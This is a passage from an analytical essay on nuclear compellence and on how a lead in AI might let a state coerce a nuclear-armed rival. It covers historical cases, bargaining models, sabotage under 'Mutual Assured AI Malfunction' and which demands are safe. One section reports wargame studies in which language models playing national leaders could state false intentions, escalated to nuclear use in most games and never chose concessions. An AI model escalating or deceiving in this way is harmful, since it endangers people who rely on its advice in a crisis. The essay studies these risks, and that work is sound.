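| US to China, 2025 | Open markets, curb fentanyl chemicals | Some income and control over trade | Both | Truce dates, later extended | Tariff cuts | Concessions by both sides | Small concessions |

The target did what the compeller asked only in Cuba, in the border crisis of 1969 and at Kargil. In Cuba and at Kargil it gave up a position it had held for weeks or months, and in 1969 China only had to attend talks. No target gave up weapons based at home or territory it had held for years. Kargil is a doubtful example of coercion, because Indian troops were already retaking the posts by force.

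The other columns distinguish successes from failures less well. Kennedy's deadline worked, Khrushchev's did not, and China gave way in 1969 without being given one. The compeller had to make the next risky move in most of the failures, but so did the United States over the missiles in Cuba, where it got its way. Assurance mattered in Cuba, yet China agreed to talks with the Soviet Union while expecting it to attack.

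These features also tend to occur together. A small demand is easier to explain away at home, and the promise that comes with it is easier to believe. There are too few cases to tell how much each feature contributed, although the size of the demand seems to have mattered most. Military superiority did not determine the outcomes, since the United States was far stronger than North Korea and the Soviet Union could have overrun West Berlin.

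### Ten nuclear threats since 1945

Most of these compellers never threatened to use nuclear weapons to get what they demanded. Downes and Glaser looked for cases in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon if the target refused. In a 2024 draft, they found only ten such threats since 1945, in nine cases, and judged that three contributed to success.

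The three successes were against Japan in 1945, over Cuba in 1962, and in the second Soviet threat to China in 1969. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Truman warned Japan to expect "a rain of ruin from the air" if it did not surrender. Most of the Japanese cabinet believed that more atomic bombs would follow, but it remained divided until the emperor intervened. The Soviet Union had also just invaded Manchuria, and historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the invasion mattered more.

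Japan had no nuclear weapons. In eight of the ten threats, at least one target had them, and two of those eight threats succeeded. The six that did not succeed include the two Berlin ultimatums, the first Soviet threat to China and India's mobilisation of 2001–02.

The remaining two failures show how easily a nuclear threat can go wrong. In November 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, tried to make Britain and France halt their attack on Egypt by asking the British prime minister what would happen to Britain if a stronger state attacked it with "rocket weapons". Both countries halted, but almost certainly because of American economic pressure. The Soviet Union could not yet carry out the threat, and it does not seem to have worried the British government very much.

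In October 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make peace. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew in circles over the polar ice. Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to notice the alert without the American public noticing, so he kept it limited, which made it look like a bluff. He also failed to connect it clearly to a demand, so Soviet leaders, who were in the middle of their crisis with China, had to guess what he wanted.

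The success rate of two in eight is only a rough guide because it depends on which cases are included and how they are classified. Leaving out Nixon's alert because it was so confusing, and the Berlin and India–Pakistan cases because their spoken nuclear threats were deterrent, raises the rate to two in four. Counting 1969 as a failure because China conceded nothing at the talks lowers it to one in eight. Even Cuba is weak evidence that nuclear threats themselves work, because Khrushchev decided to withdraw before he heard about the highest American alert. He was afraid that an invasion of Cuba would lead to nuclear war.

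### Threats that a target sees coming

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, distinguish threats that take the target by surprise from threats it could have avoided by leaving the crisis earlier. They expect the balance of nuclear forces to affect the outcome only when the threat is a surprise.

Suppose there are ten possible targets. One would accept a risk of war of up to 1 percent, another up to 2 percent, and so on up to 10 percent. The compeller's nuclear threat would create a risk of 4.5 percent. If all ten targets foresee this, the four with the lowest limits will give way before the compeller makes the threat. The other six have already decided to bear the risk, so the threat fails against all of them.

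If nobody foresees the threat, all ten targets are still in the crisis when the compeller makes it, and four give way. If a compeller with a much larger nuclear advantage was willing to create a risk of 7.5 percent, seven of the ten would give way to a surprise threat, but a foreseen threat would again fail against every target still in the crisis. Greater strength therefore improves the success rate of threats only when they are a surprise, although it also makes more targets give way before a threat they foresee is made.

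Foreseen threats sometimes work in practice, because a target can misjudge how much the compeller cares. The outcome then depends on what the two sides do during the crisis. Khrushchev let his deadlines over Berlin pass, which suggested that he would not act, whereas the Soviet Union made an attack on China seem possible by asking other governments how they would react to one.

Downes and Glaser classify four of the ten threats as at least partial surprises. Two of those four worked, compared with one of the six that targets could foresee. This is roughly what their theory predicts, but ten cases are too few to test it.

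The two types are also hard to separate. Downes and Glaser treat 1969 as a case in which the target could have left the crisis earlier, yet they think Mao gave almost no thought to nuclear war when he ordered the ambush on Zhenbao. Khrushchev expected the missiles in Cuba to be ready before the Americans found them. So in both successes against a nuclear-armed state, the target had entered a nuclear crisis without meaning to. Downes and Glaser handle such cases by treating surprise as a matter of degree, which is sensible but makes their theory harder to prove wrong.

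### What a sudden AI advance could change

A rival that refuses an AI leader's demand bases its refusal on what it thinks the leader can do. If the leader then developed a much better way to find submarines or disrupt nuclear command systems, the rival would have to reconsider, as Japan did after Hiroshima. A sudden advance might therefore win a concession that the same advance spread over five years would not.

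The advance would have to change what each side could do to the other in a nuclear war, which better factories or drones would not do. If the rival could still destroy the leader's cities, it would mostly learn from a surprise that the leader cared more about the dispute than it had thought.

The leader would also have to reveal its new capability for the rival to fear it. The United States could destroy Hiroshima without making its next bomb any less effective. But a rival that learns its submarines can be found may change where they patrol, and one that learns of a flaw in its command network will look for it. Keeping the capability secret preserves it but gives the rival no new reason to concede.

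The surprise would not last long, either. About a month after the bombing of Nagasaki, Stalin cabled his foreign minister in London to concede nothing on Romania. A rival that follows AI closely may expect an advance and prepare for it by building more missiles or deciding to stand firm.

Strong conventional forces could even make the leader's nuclear threats less convincing. As Downes and Glaser point out, a target may doubt that a state would use nuclear weapons if it could get what it wanted without them and with few losses. A nuclear threat is easier to believe when a conventional war would bring the compeller heavy losses. An AI leader with excellent conventional weapons might therefore do better to threaten a conventional attack, although doing so against a nuclear-armed rival would also risk nuclear war.

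### The dispute over larger datasets

Scholars have also looked for patterns in much larger sets of cases, including in two studies published in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* (CNAS 2014). In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, nuclear-armed states succeeded with ten of their 50 compellent threats, a lower rate than states without nuclear weapons achieved. Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, which he divided into 52 pairs of opponents, and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail.

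Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that compellent threats work better when the state making them can credibly threaten to seize the thing in dispute and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition well. Kroenig argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent can do more damage than it would suffer, so it will run greater risks.

The findings differ partly because the studies count different things. Kroenig counts crises, many of which involved no compellent threat, and a state can "win" a crisis by deterring its opponent. But Sechser and Fuhrmann also looked separately at nuclear-armed targets and found that a larger arsenal did not help the compeller. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, who used crisis data like Kroenig's, found that the advantage of having nuclear weapons shrank or disappeared when both sides had them.

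Downes and Glaser count a nuclear compellent threat in only 12 percent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 50 cases and 17 percent of Kroenig's. The larger datasets are therefore mainly evidence about whether owning nuclear weapons helps a state get its way. That evidence is still relevant to an AI leader, which might hope that its lead would bring concessions without an explicit threat.

Nicholas Anderson, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have argued that a state can gain concessions simply by acquiring nuclear weapons. Such concessions would be easy to miss. But Downes and Glaser note that allies made the concessions in three of the argument's four examples. The fourth is American recognition of Communist China, for which Washington had other reasons, such as isolating the Soviet Union. Downes and Glaser also think a target has good reason to wait, since a threat may never come, and if one does,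 the target can usually still concede.

### Nuclear crises between language models

Since real nuclear crises are rare, some researchers have simulated them with large language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

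On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, truthfully or not, and then privately chose an action. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one without telling the opponent.

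At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and alerts as well as attacks. They de-escalated after 18 percent of the actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more dangerous. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline, usually after showing restraint. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, and was much more willing to escalate in those. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not have caused the whole change.

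The 25 percent figure happens to match the two successes in eight that Downes and Glaser found, but it measures de-escalation. A model de-escalated if it chose a less violent action, whether or not it did what its opponent wanted. By that standard, a state that switched from nuclear strikes to a conventional invasion would have de-escalated.

The rules also made concessions unattractive. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A game could end in victory, surrender, mutual destruction or a time limit, but not in a negotiated settlement. Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles in exchange for a US promise not to invade Cuba, and claim to have achieved something. In Payne's game, a similar retreat would mainly have brought a player closer to losing.

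Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games produce data about language models and little evidence of how people would behave. They suspect that the models escalate partly because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials' private doubts seldom reach the training data.

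Some direct evidence suggests that models and people differ. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few to firmly establish all of his findings, and newer models may behave differently. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of the games were in English, and other research suggests that the values models express vary with the language of the prompt.

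Payne's results are more useful as a warning to governments that might ask such models for advice in a crisis. Officials who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious, and might not have found out they were wrong until the last hours of an ultimatum.

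## Deadlines and stalling when an AI lead may grow or fade

An AI leader that sets a deadline needs its threat to stay just as frightening until the deadline arrives. The rival has good reason to wait if the lead is shrinking. If the lead is growing, the rival may worry more about what the leader will be able to demand next year than about the present demand.

### Two speeds

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy argues that nuclear risk generally limits what a state can extract from a nuclear-armed rival, however rich the state is. By his estimate, the United States and South Korea together have an economic advantage of about a thousand to one over North Korea, yet they can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes.

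He thinks whether AI changes this depends on how fast AI progress becomes military advantage and how fast the threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes first, there is a dangerous period when a rival's arsenal is less safe than usual.

A rival can adapt without equally good AI, for example by hiding its mobile missile launchers under netting, building decoys or making the launchers drive faster. But adaptation can be slow. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union took a while to make them quieter. Even then, the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

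The leader's armed forces will also adopt new capabilities more slowly than the technology advances. They would have to test a new capability, rewrite their plans and convince a president that it worked, and they could not rehearse a disarming attack on the real target.

A rival would notice if the United States built new missile defences or put thousands of sensors in the ocean, and would have time to respond. It might not notice if American computers became much better at analysing intelligence the United States already collects. A hidden advance like this would help a state planning a surprise attack, but not one trying to compel a rival, because a state has to reveal a capability to frighten anyone with it.

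### Could a large lead remove the limit?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They thought that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, that state might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. A later essay by Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), adds that such a state might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

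Pimpale describes in more detail how this could happen. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defender will run out of money first. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford large numbers of satellites and underwater drones to find the rival's submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop whatever survived a first strike.

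The tenfold saving looks optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on making and launching their products and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. He also expects parts to become much cheaper, because their prices include a lot of engineering work, but factories, materials and launches would still cost money.

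Pimpale's projects would also take years to build and be easy to see. The rival could respond by building more missiles, though Pimpale thinks it would eventually lose that race because each new missile would cost more than the means of stopping it. It could also take more desperate measures. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state might automate its launch system, or threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which missile defences could not stop and which would risk a nuclear winter. These measures might preserve deterrence, but they would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

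Pimpale may be right that a large enough lead would eventually remove the limit. Until then, the leader has to bargain with a rival that can still retaliate and may foresee such a lead.

### How long is the lead?

Estimates of the American AI lead over China vary widely. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. It measured how long Chinese developers took to match American scores on an index that combines many tests. Hendrycks and Khoja report that two of their critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, put the two countries "probably only months apart" in AI capabilities. President Trump claimed a lead of at least a year but did not explain what he was measuring.

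None of these is an estimate of a military lead. A test score does not show how soon an army could use a model, or how soon another army could defend against it. Scores for published models also leave out whatever companies and governments have not released.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead and by how much. A leader that believes its lead will last a year may make a demand of a rival that expects to catch up within months. Rendall and colleagues also report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, since a rival could steal a finished model instead of developing its own.

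### When the lead is fading

Suppose the leader develops a powerful new AI system on January 1 and its rival is four months behind. The leader's armed forces need three months to turn the system into something they can use, such as a better way to disrupt the rival's military communications. On April 1 the leader threatens to use it unless the rival complies within six months, the same deadline Khrushchev gave the West in 1958.

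The rival has a similar AI system by May 1. If its armed forces also take three months, they can defend themselves or respond in kind by August 1. The ultimatum expires on October 1, two months too late. The rival might be ready even sooner if it found a simple countermeasure that needed no advanced AI.

A two-month deadline would expire on June 1, before the lead ended. But even a willing rival might be unable to meet a complicated demand that quickly. It could also begin to comply and stop once it had caught up. If dismantling a weapons programme takes a year, a four-month lead may help start the process but cannot ensure that the rival finishes it.

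A rival that would concede if its only alternative were to refuse may do better by stalling. Suppose conceding would be a loss of 10 and the threatened attack a loss of 40. If refusing would bring a 50 percent chance of attack, the expected loss would be 20, so the rival should concede rather than refuse. But if proposing talks and asking for clarifications would leave only a 15 percent chance of attack before the rival catches up, the expected loss from stalling would be 6, so it should stall.

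An AI leader whose advantage may fade has reason to hurry, as the United States arguably did before the Soviet Union built its own bomb. But hurrying may also lead the rival to conclude that it would gain by waiting.

A rival that is four months behind may stay four months behind. If both sides advance at the same speed, the rival will match today's American models in four months, but by then the Americans will have better ones. The rival can then outlast any particular threat, but the American lead will remain. Stalling still helps if newer models do not let the leader do much more harm to the rival. If each new model is considerably more dangerous than the last, the rival gains nothing by waiting and may become steadily more exposed.

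### When the lead is growing

A rival that expects to fall further behind has to consider how much stronger the leader will be when it makes its next demand. According to Rendall and colleagues, analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth, and the resulting shifts in power, as a cause of war. Political scientists such as James Fearon and Robert Powell have used models to show why bargaining can fail in this situation, even when war would hurt both sides.

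In a simple version, the leader and the rival divide something worth 1 this year and again next year. A conflict now would settle the division for both years. The rival could expect to win a share p each year and lose c each year from the fighting, so fighting now is worth 2(p − c) to it.

If the rival settles instead, the most it can get this year is everything, which is worth 1. Next year it will be weaker and could expect to win only a smaller share, p′, by fighting. The leader will then offer it just enough to prevent a fight, which is p′ − c, or nothing if that is negative. No settlement can satisfy the rival if

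2(p − c) > 1 + max(0, p′ − c)

Suppose the share a rival could win by fighting would fall from 0.8 this year to 0.1 next year, and conflict would reduce its payoff by 0.1 a year. Fighting now is worth 1.4 to the rival over the two years, while the best possible settlement is worth 1.0. Bargaining fails even if the leader offers everything this year, because the rival cannot trust it to be generous next year.

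A settlement can prevent a conflict if the change is slow enough. If the rival's share fell only to 0.5 next year, the rival could still expect 0.4 then. A settlement could then be worth 1.4 in total, which is just enough.

A binding promise could also solve the problem. In the first example, the rival would settle if the leader gave it everything this year and could guarantee it 0.4 next year. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage, since other states could no longer put much pressure on it. He suggests that American developers could design their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that rule. The United States might not want to limit itself this way, and China would need a way to verify that the AI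 had the rule.

Delaney also points out that a leader strong enough to dominate its rival might decide that doing so was not worth the resources. The rival could hope for this, but its survival would then depend on the leader's preferences.

In the model, the rival is far better informed than a real government would be. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's main approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. If they expect the leader's progress to slow, they have little reason to fight now. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports suggest Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, severe disadvantage.

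Boasting of an ever-growing lead may make a government's threats more impressive, but it also gives its rival a reason to act before the lead grows further. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani advises governments to be careful when talking publicly about racing to build a wonder weapon.

### Why sabotage may look attractive

Nuclear weapons make deliberate war much less appealing. If c, the yearly loss from conflict, rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in the first example, fighting now is worth only 0.6 to the rival, which would rather settle for 1.0. With the same shares, bargaining fails only if c is below 0.3.

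A rival may have ways to keep the leader from pulling ahead that are less harmful to itself than war, such as secretly disrupting the leader's AI projects. Suppose sabotage lowers the rival's payoff by only 0.05 a year and would preserve an expected share of 0.6. Sabotage is then worth 1.1 to the rival, more than any settlement the leader can offer, so the rival might choose sabotage even though it would never choose war.

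Sabotage could also lead to war, so the rival's expected loss from it depends on how the leader might respond. Suppose the rival would lose 5 a year from war, far more than everything in dispute is worth. If sabotage gave the rival the same expected share as fighting, 0.8, it would still be attractive as long as the chance of its causing a war was below about 5 percent. A leader could raise the risk to that level by promising to retaliate, but a frightened rival might persuade itself that the risk was lower.

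A rival that expects to catch up has much less reason to take this risk. Delaney notes that if AI progress is fairly slow, or China can keep stealing American models, the United States may never get far enough ahead for China to need sabotage. He adds that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even if it had the same models.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn the temptation to sabotage into a source of stability. They expect great powers to threaten to disable any AI project that seems likely to give a rival complete dominance, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed.

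The sabotage could range from secret interference with an AI project to open military attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss in advance what would provoke it, start with mild measures and eventually agree on inspections. Their main example of an unacceptable project is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design better AI systems without human help. They fear that a state could use this to leave its rivals far behind, or could lose control of the result.

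The paper calls its proposal deterrence, but the proposal covers several different acts. These are sorted below, like the historical cases, by whether the target must stop something it is doing or give up something it has.

| What one state does to another | Type |
|---|---|
| Threatens sabotage if it starts fully automated AI research | Deterrence |
| Threatens sabotage unless it halts research already under way | Compellence |
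| Threatens sabotage unless it admits inspectors | Compellence |
| Disables the project without making a demand | Brute force |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM, unlike Mutual Assured Destruction, relies on preemption rather than retaliation, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage may work as brute force, and the general risk of it may keep some projects from starting. But compellence requires the target to know who is attacking it and why, because otherwise it cannot work out how to make the attacks stop.

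A threat of sabotage may be much better at preventing a project than at stopping one. Suppose a project would cost a state 30 to build and be worth 100 if it succeeded, but a rival has an 80 percent chance of ruining it. Before construction starts, the expected payoff is 20, which is less than the cost, so the state should not build it. Once the state has spent the 30 and cannot recover it, continuing is still worth 20 and stopping is worth nothing, so it should continue. To make it stop, the rival would have to threaten additional punishment with an expected loss of more than 20.

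### Would the threat work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a similar objection in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, soon after the proposal appeared. A state that obeyed the threat would lose its AI programme, which is about the most it would lose by defying it, so defiance looks like the better gamble.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. Its refusal to negotiate would also warn others about its intentions. These benefits are real, but they achieve much less than making the state stop.

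The RAND researchers also doubted that anyone could carry out the threat. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think modern AI is much more fragile than this suggests, because it depends on enormous data centres, scarce chips and companies with poor security. Delaney likewise says computing power is currently very concentrated. A rival may therefore be able to cause serious delays, but it is much less certain that the rival could stop a determined government from rebuilding.

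David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mainly objects that sabotage may only delay a rival. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that developers can usually return to an earlier copy of a damaged model, and that disabling enough of the hardware is hard. In the policy exercises Abecassis had seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed both sides but never stopped either. A few months' delay may not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that its rival will. The threatening state would then have to add broader attacks, which would be much more likely to start a war.

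A rival that expects to catch up, though, might need only a few months. Even if sabotage could not stop the leader, it might keep the lead from growing while the rival improved its defences.

### Where is the line?

Abecassis also thinks a threat against automated AI research would be hard to apply because there may be no clear moment when the research becomes automated. Each new model helps researchers a little more than the last, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. He fears that once AI did all the research, progress might be too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have superintelligence arriving months or years after research is automated.

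Gradual progress also blurs the distinction between deterrence and compellence. Rendall and colleagues say AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. A demand not to automate the rest of that work would be deterrent only while people still did an important share of it. If the rival waited until it was sure the line had been crossed, it would be demanding that the leader abandon a working project it had already paid for.

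Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague lines can still deter. No state has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. This is a reasonable answer for deterrence, because a cautious state can stay well short of a line without knowing exactly where it is. It helps less with compellence, because a government told to stop has to know which projects to close and how much it must do before the other side lifts the threat.

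The rival must also know what is happening inside foreign laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal implies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with espionage and move gradually towards inspections, which would partly avoid the problem. But inspectors would also learn where the important equipment was, much as inspections under the Baruch Plan would have helped American bombers find Soviet factories.

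Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily than a change in how a laboratory does its research. But countries already make such chips and run such data centres, so even drawing the line there would now largely mean demanding that they stop or give something up.

### How likely is it?

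Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of all three.

These estimates are one analyst's judgments. The last one, the chance that the United States would back down, looks high, since past studies found that compellence worked only about a third of the time, and Delaney says that giving in might look weak to Americans. If that chance were 35 percent, the overall probability would fall to about 15 percent. However, China would already have carried out attacks by then, so the United States would have less reason to think it was bluffing. Delaney also thinks the United States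 would find it easier to agree if China limited its own AI development in return.

### Making sabotage less useful

The RAND critics would rather make AI projects harder to sabotage. Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured Destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides would constantly prepare to strike first and watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

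Mazarr's case depends partly on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If he is right, the balance of power will change slowly enough for the two sides to keep adjusting their bargain. Hendrycks and Khoja fear a sudden leap, after which a promise not to attack would leave the weaker side with nothing to bargain with. A rival may have to decide how to respond before anyone can settle this disagreement.

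Better protection also takes time to build. A rival that can sabotage the leader's projects today but expects them to be safe in a year has a reason to act now. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against defences that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But weak security makes the leader's models easier for anyone to steal. The leader would probably do best to protect its projects early, before they are powerful enough to frighten its rival into attacking them.

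## Which demands an AI leader could make safely

Targets in the historical cases mostly gave way when they had little to lose by complying, so an AI leader should choose its demands mainly by how little its rival would lose. A demand is safe here if pressing it is unlikely to make the rival risk nuclear war or attack the leader's AI projects.

Five questions help to judge whether a demand is safe. Would complying endanger the rival's government or its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack? Could the leader check compliance without exposing nuclear secrets? Could the rival take back its concession if the leader cheated? Could the rival present the result as an exchange? And what would the leader do if the rival refused?

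The table applies these questions to six kinds of demand, ordered by judgement from least to most dangerous. There is a fair amount of historical evidence about the top and bottom rows, but no government seems to have yet demanded that a nuclear-armed rival halt its AI programme.

| Demand | Danger to government or second strike | Checking | Can the rival reverse it? | An exchange? | If the rival refuses |
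|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not start something new | Usually none | Often easy | Yes | Not needed | Leader responds only if the rival acts |
| Stop stealing AI models | Small, unless the rival needs theft to keep up | In the leader's own networks, imperfectly | Yes | Both could limit spying | Better security, sanctions |
| Limit AI training on both sides, with inspections | Small, if the limits don't preserve the leader's advantage | Hard, especially for military computers | Yes, after some delay | Yes | Leader keeps training |
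| Halt the rival's AI programme alone | Possibly severe in future | Harder still | It can restart, but not recover lost time | Hardly | Sanctions, sabotage or retreat |
| Limit the rival's nuclear forces | Direct danger to second strike | May reveal where weapons are | Slowly | Only if the leader accepts limits too | Arms race or retreat |
| Disarm or change the government | Extreme | Reveals the whole arsenal | Hardly | No | War or public retreat |

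### Asking for restraint

Deterrent demands are usually the safest. For example, the leader might ask its rival not to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several states have recently given assurances about this. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule, because automation may appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. Outsiders also could not tell whether an officer had made a decision or just approved a machine's advice unless they had access to the command system. The leader could probably get a mutual promise, but not much proof that its rival was keeping it.

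Some deterrent demands would make the rival give up much more. "Do not attack our data centres" requires no change in the rival's behaviour, but sabotage may be the rival's last way to keep the leader from dominating it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. If that is right, a rival might promise to leave the data centres alone and break the promise as soon as it became frightened.

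A demand to stop stealing model weights is compellent. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without training it. Ending the theft would leave the rival's government and arsenal untouched, and the rival would not have to admit that it had stolen anything. The leader could look for break-ins on its own networks, although it might miss the most skilful ones.

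In September 2015, while the United States was considering sanctions over Chinese hacking, Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. At least one security company saw fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Pakistan's promise to stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir had a similar history. China and Pakistan could make these promises easily because they could later break them quietly.

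The demand that a rival stop stealing models becomes more dangerous as the leader's advantage grows. Delaney noted that if China could keep stealing American models, it might never fall far enough behind to need sabotage. Closing off theft could therefore make sabotage more attractive. But if the rival refuses to stop, the leader can protect its models better, which requires no threat and no decision by the rival.

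### Limits on both sides

A shared limit on AI training requires both the leader and the rival to give something up. How much each gives up depends on where the limit is set. Suppose the leader has trained its best model with 100 units of computing power and the rival has used 40. A common ceiling of 100 would let the rival catch up, but a rule holding each side to its current level would preserve the leader's advantage, and the rival would have good reason to see it as a one-sided demand.

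Inspectors would have to learn what each side's computers were doing without learning much else. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code at a data centre and report only whether the centre was building a dangerous new model, though they call the idea speculative. A human inspector would remember the secrets he saw there, but using an AI would require each government to trust that the other had not tampered with it. Computers that a state uses to design nuclear warheads might also be able to train AI models, and no nuclear power would readily open them to foreigners.

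Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting advanced chips would then no longer be enough. So a limit might last only a few years, though that could be long enough to make AI safer.

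The leader would not need to threaten the rival to get this agreement. If the rival refused, the leader could keep training its own models, as it would have done anyway.

### A halt by the rival alone

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States race ahead in AI and use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not start a preventive war first. Even if China did not, the United States would have to intimidate it into accepting the regime, or disarm it and overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

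The danger of demanding a one-sided halt is hard to estimate because it depends on what the rival thinks AI is for. Suppose nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000 for the rival. If it sees AI only as an important industry, a halt might be a loss of 20, and by Powell's formula it should give way once the risk of war reaches 2 percent. But if it also thinks a halt would bring a 20 percent chance of ending up at the leader's mercy, and that this would be as bad as nuclear war, its expected loss from a halt is 220, and it should hold out until the risk of war reaches 22 percent.

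If the leader would gain 220 from the halt, it would accept a risk of up to 18 percent (220/1,220). The rival would still be the more determined side, and the two could create a very large danger before either gave way.

A rival with this second view would value its AI programme much as North Korea values its nuclear weapons, although an arsenal protects a state today and an AI programme may protect it only in several years. A rival that trusted its second strike could safely pause for a while. It could also restart if the leader broke a promise, since it would still have its chips and engineers. But it could not recover the lost time. A rival that was four months behind and stopped for a year would be sixteen months behind when it resumed, if the leader had kept working.

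Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. China might therefore give up its most advanced projects fairly readily. But if Washington risked a crisis to stop those projects, Beijing might well conclude that they were worth more than it had thought.

The leader would also have few good ways to respond to a refusal. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes the record of using sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously." Sabotage might delay the rival's programme, but that would be brute force rather than coercion, and the rival could sabotage the leader's programme in return.

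### Arsenals and governments

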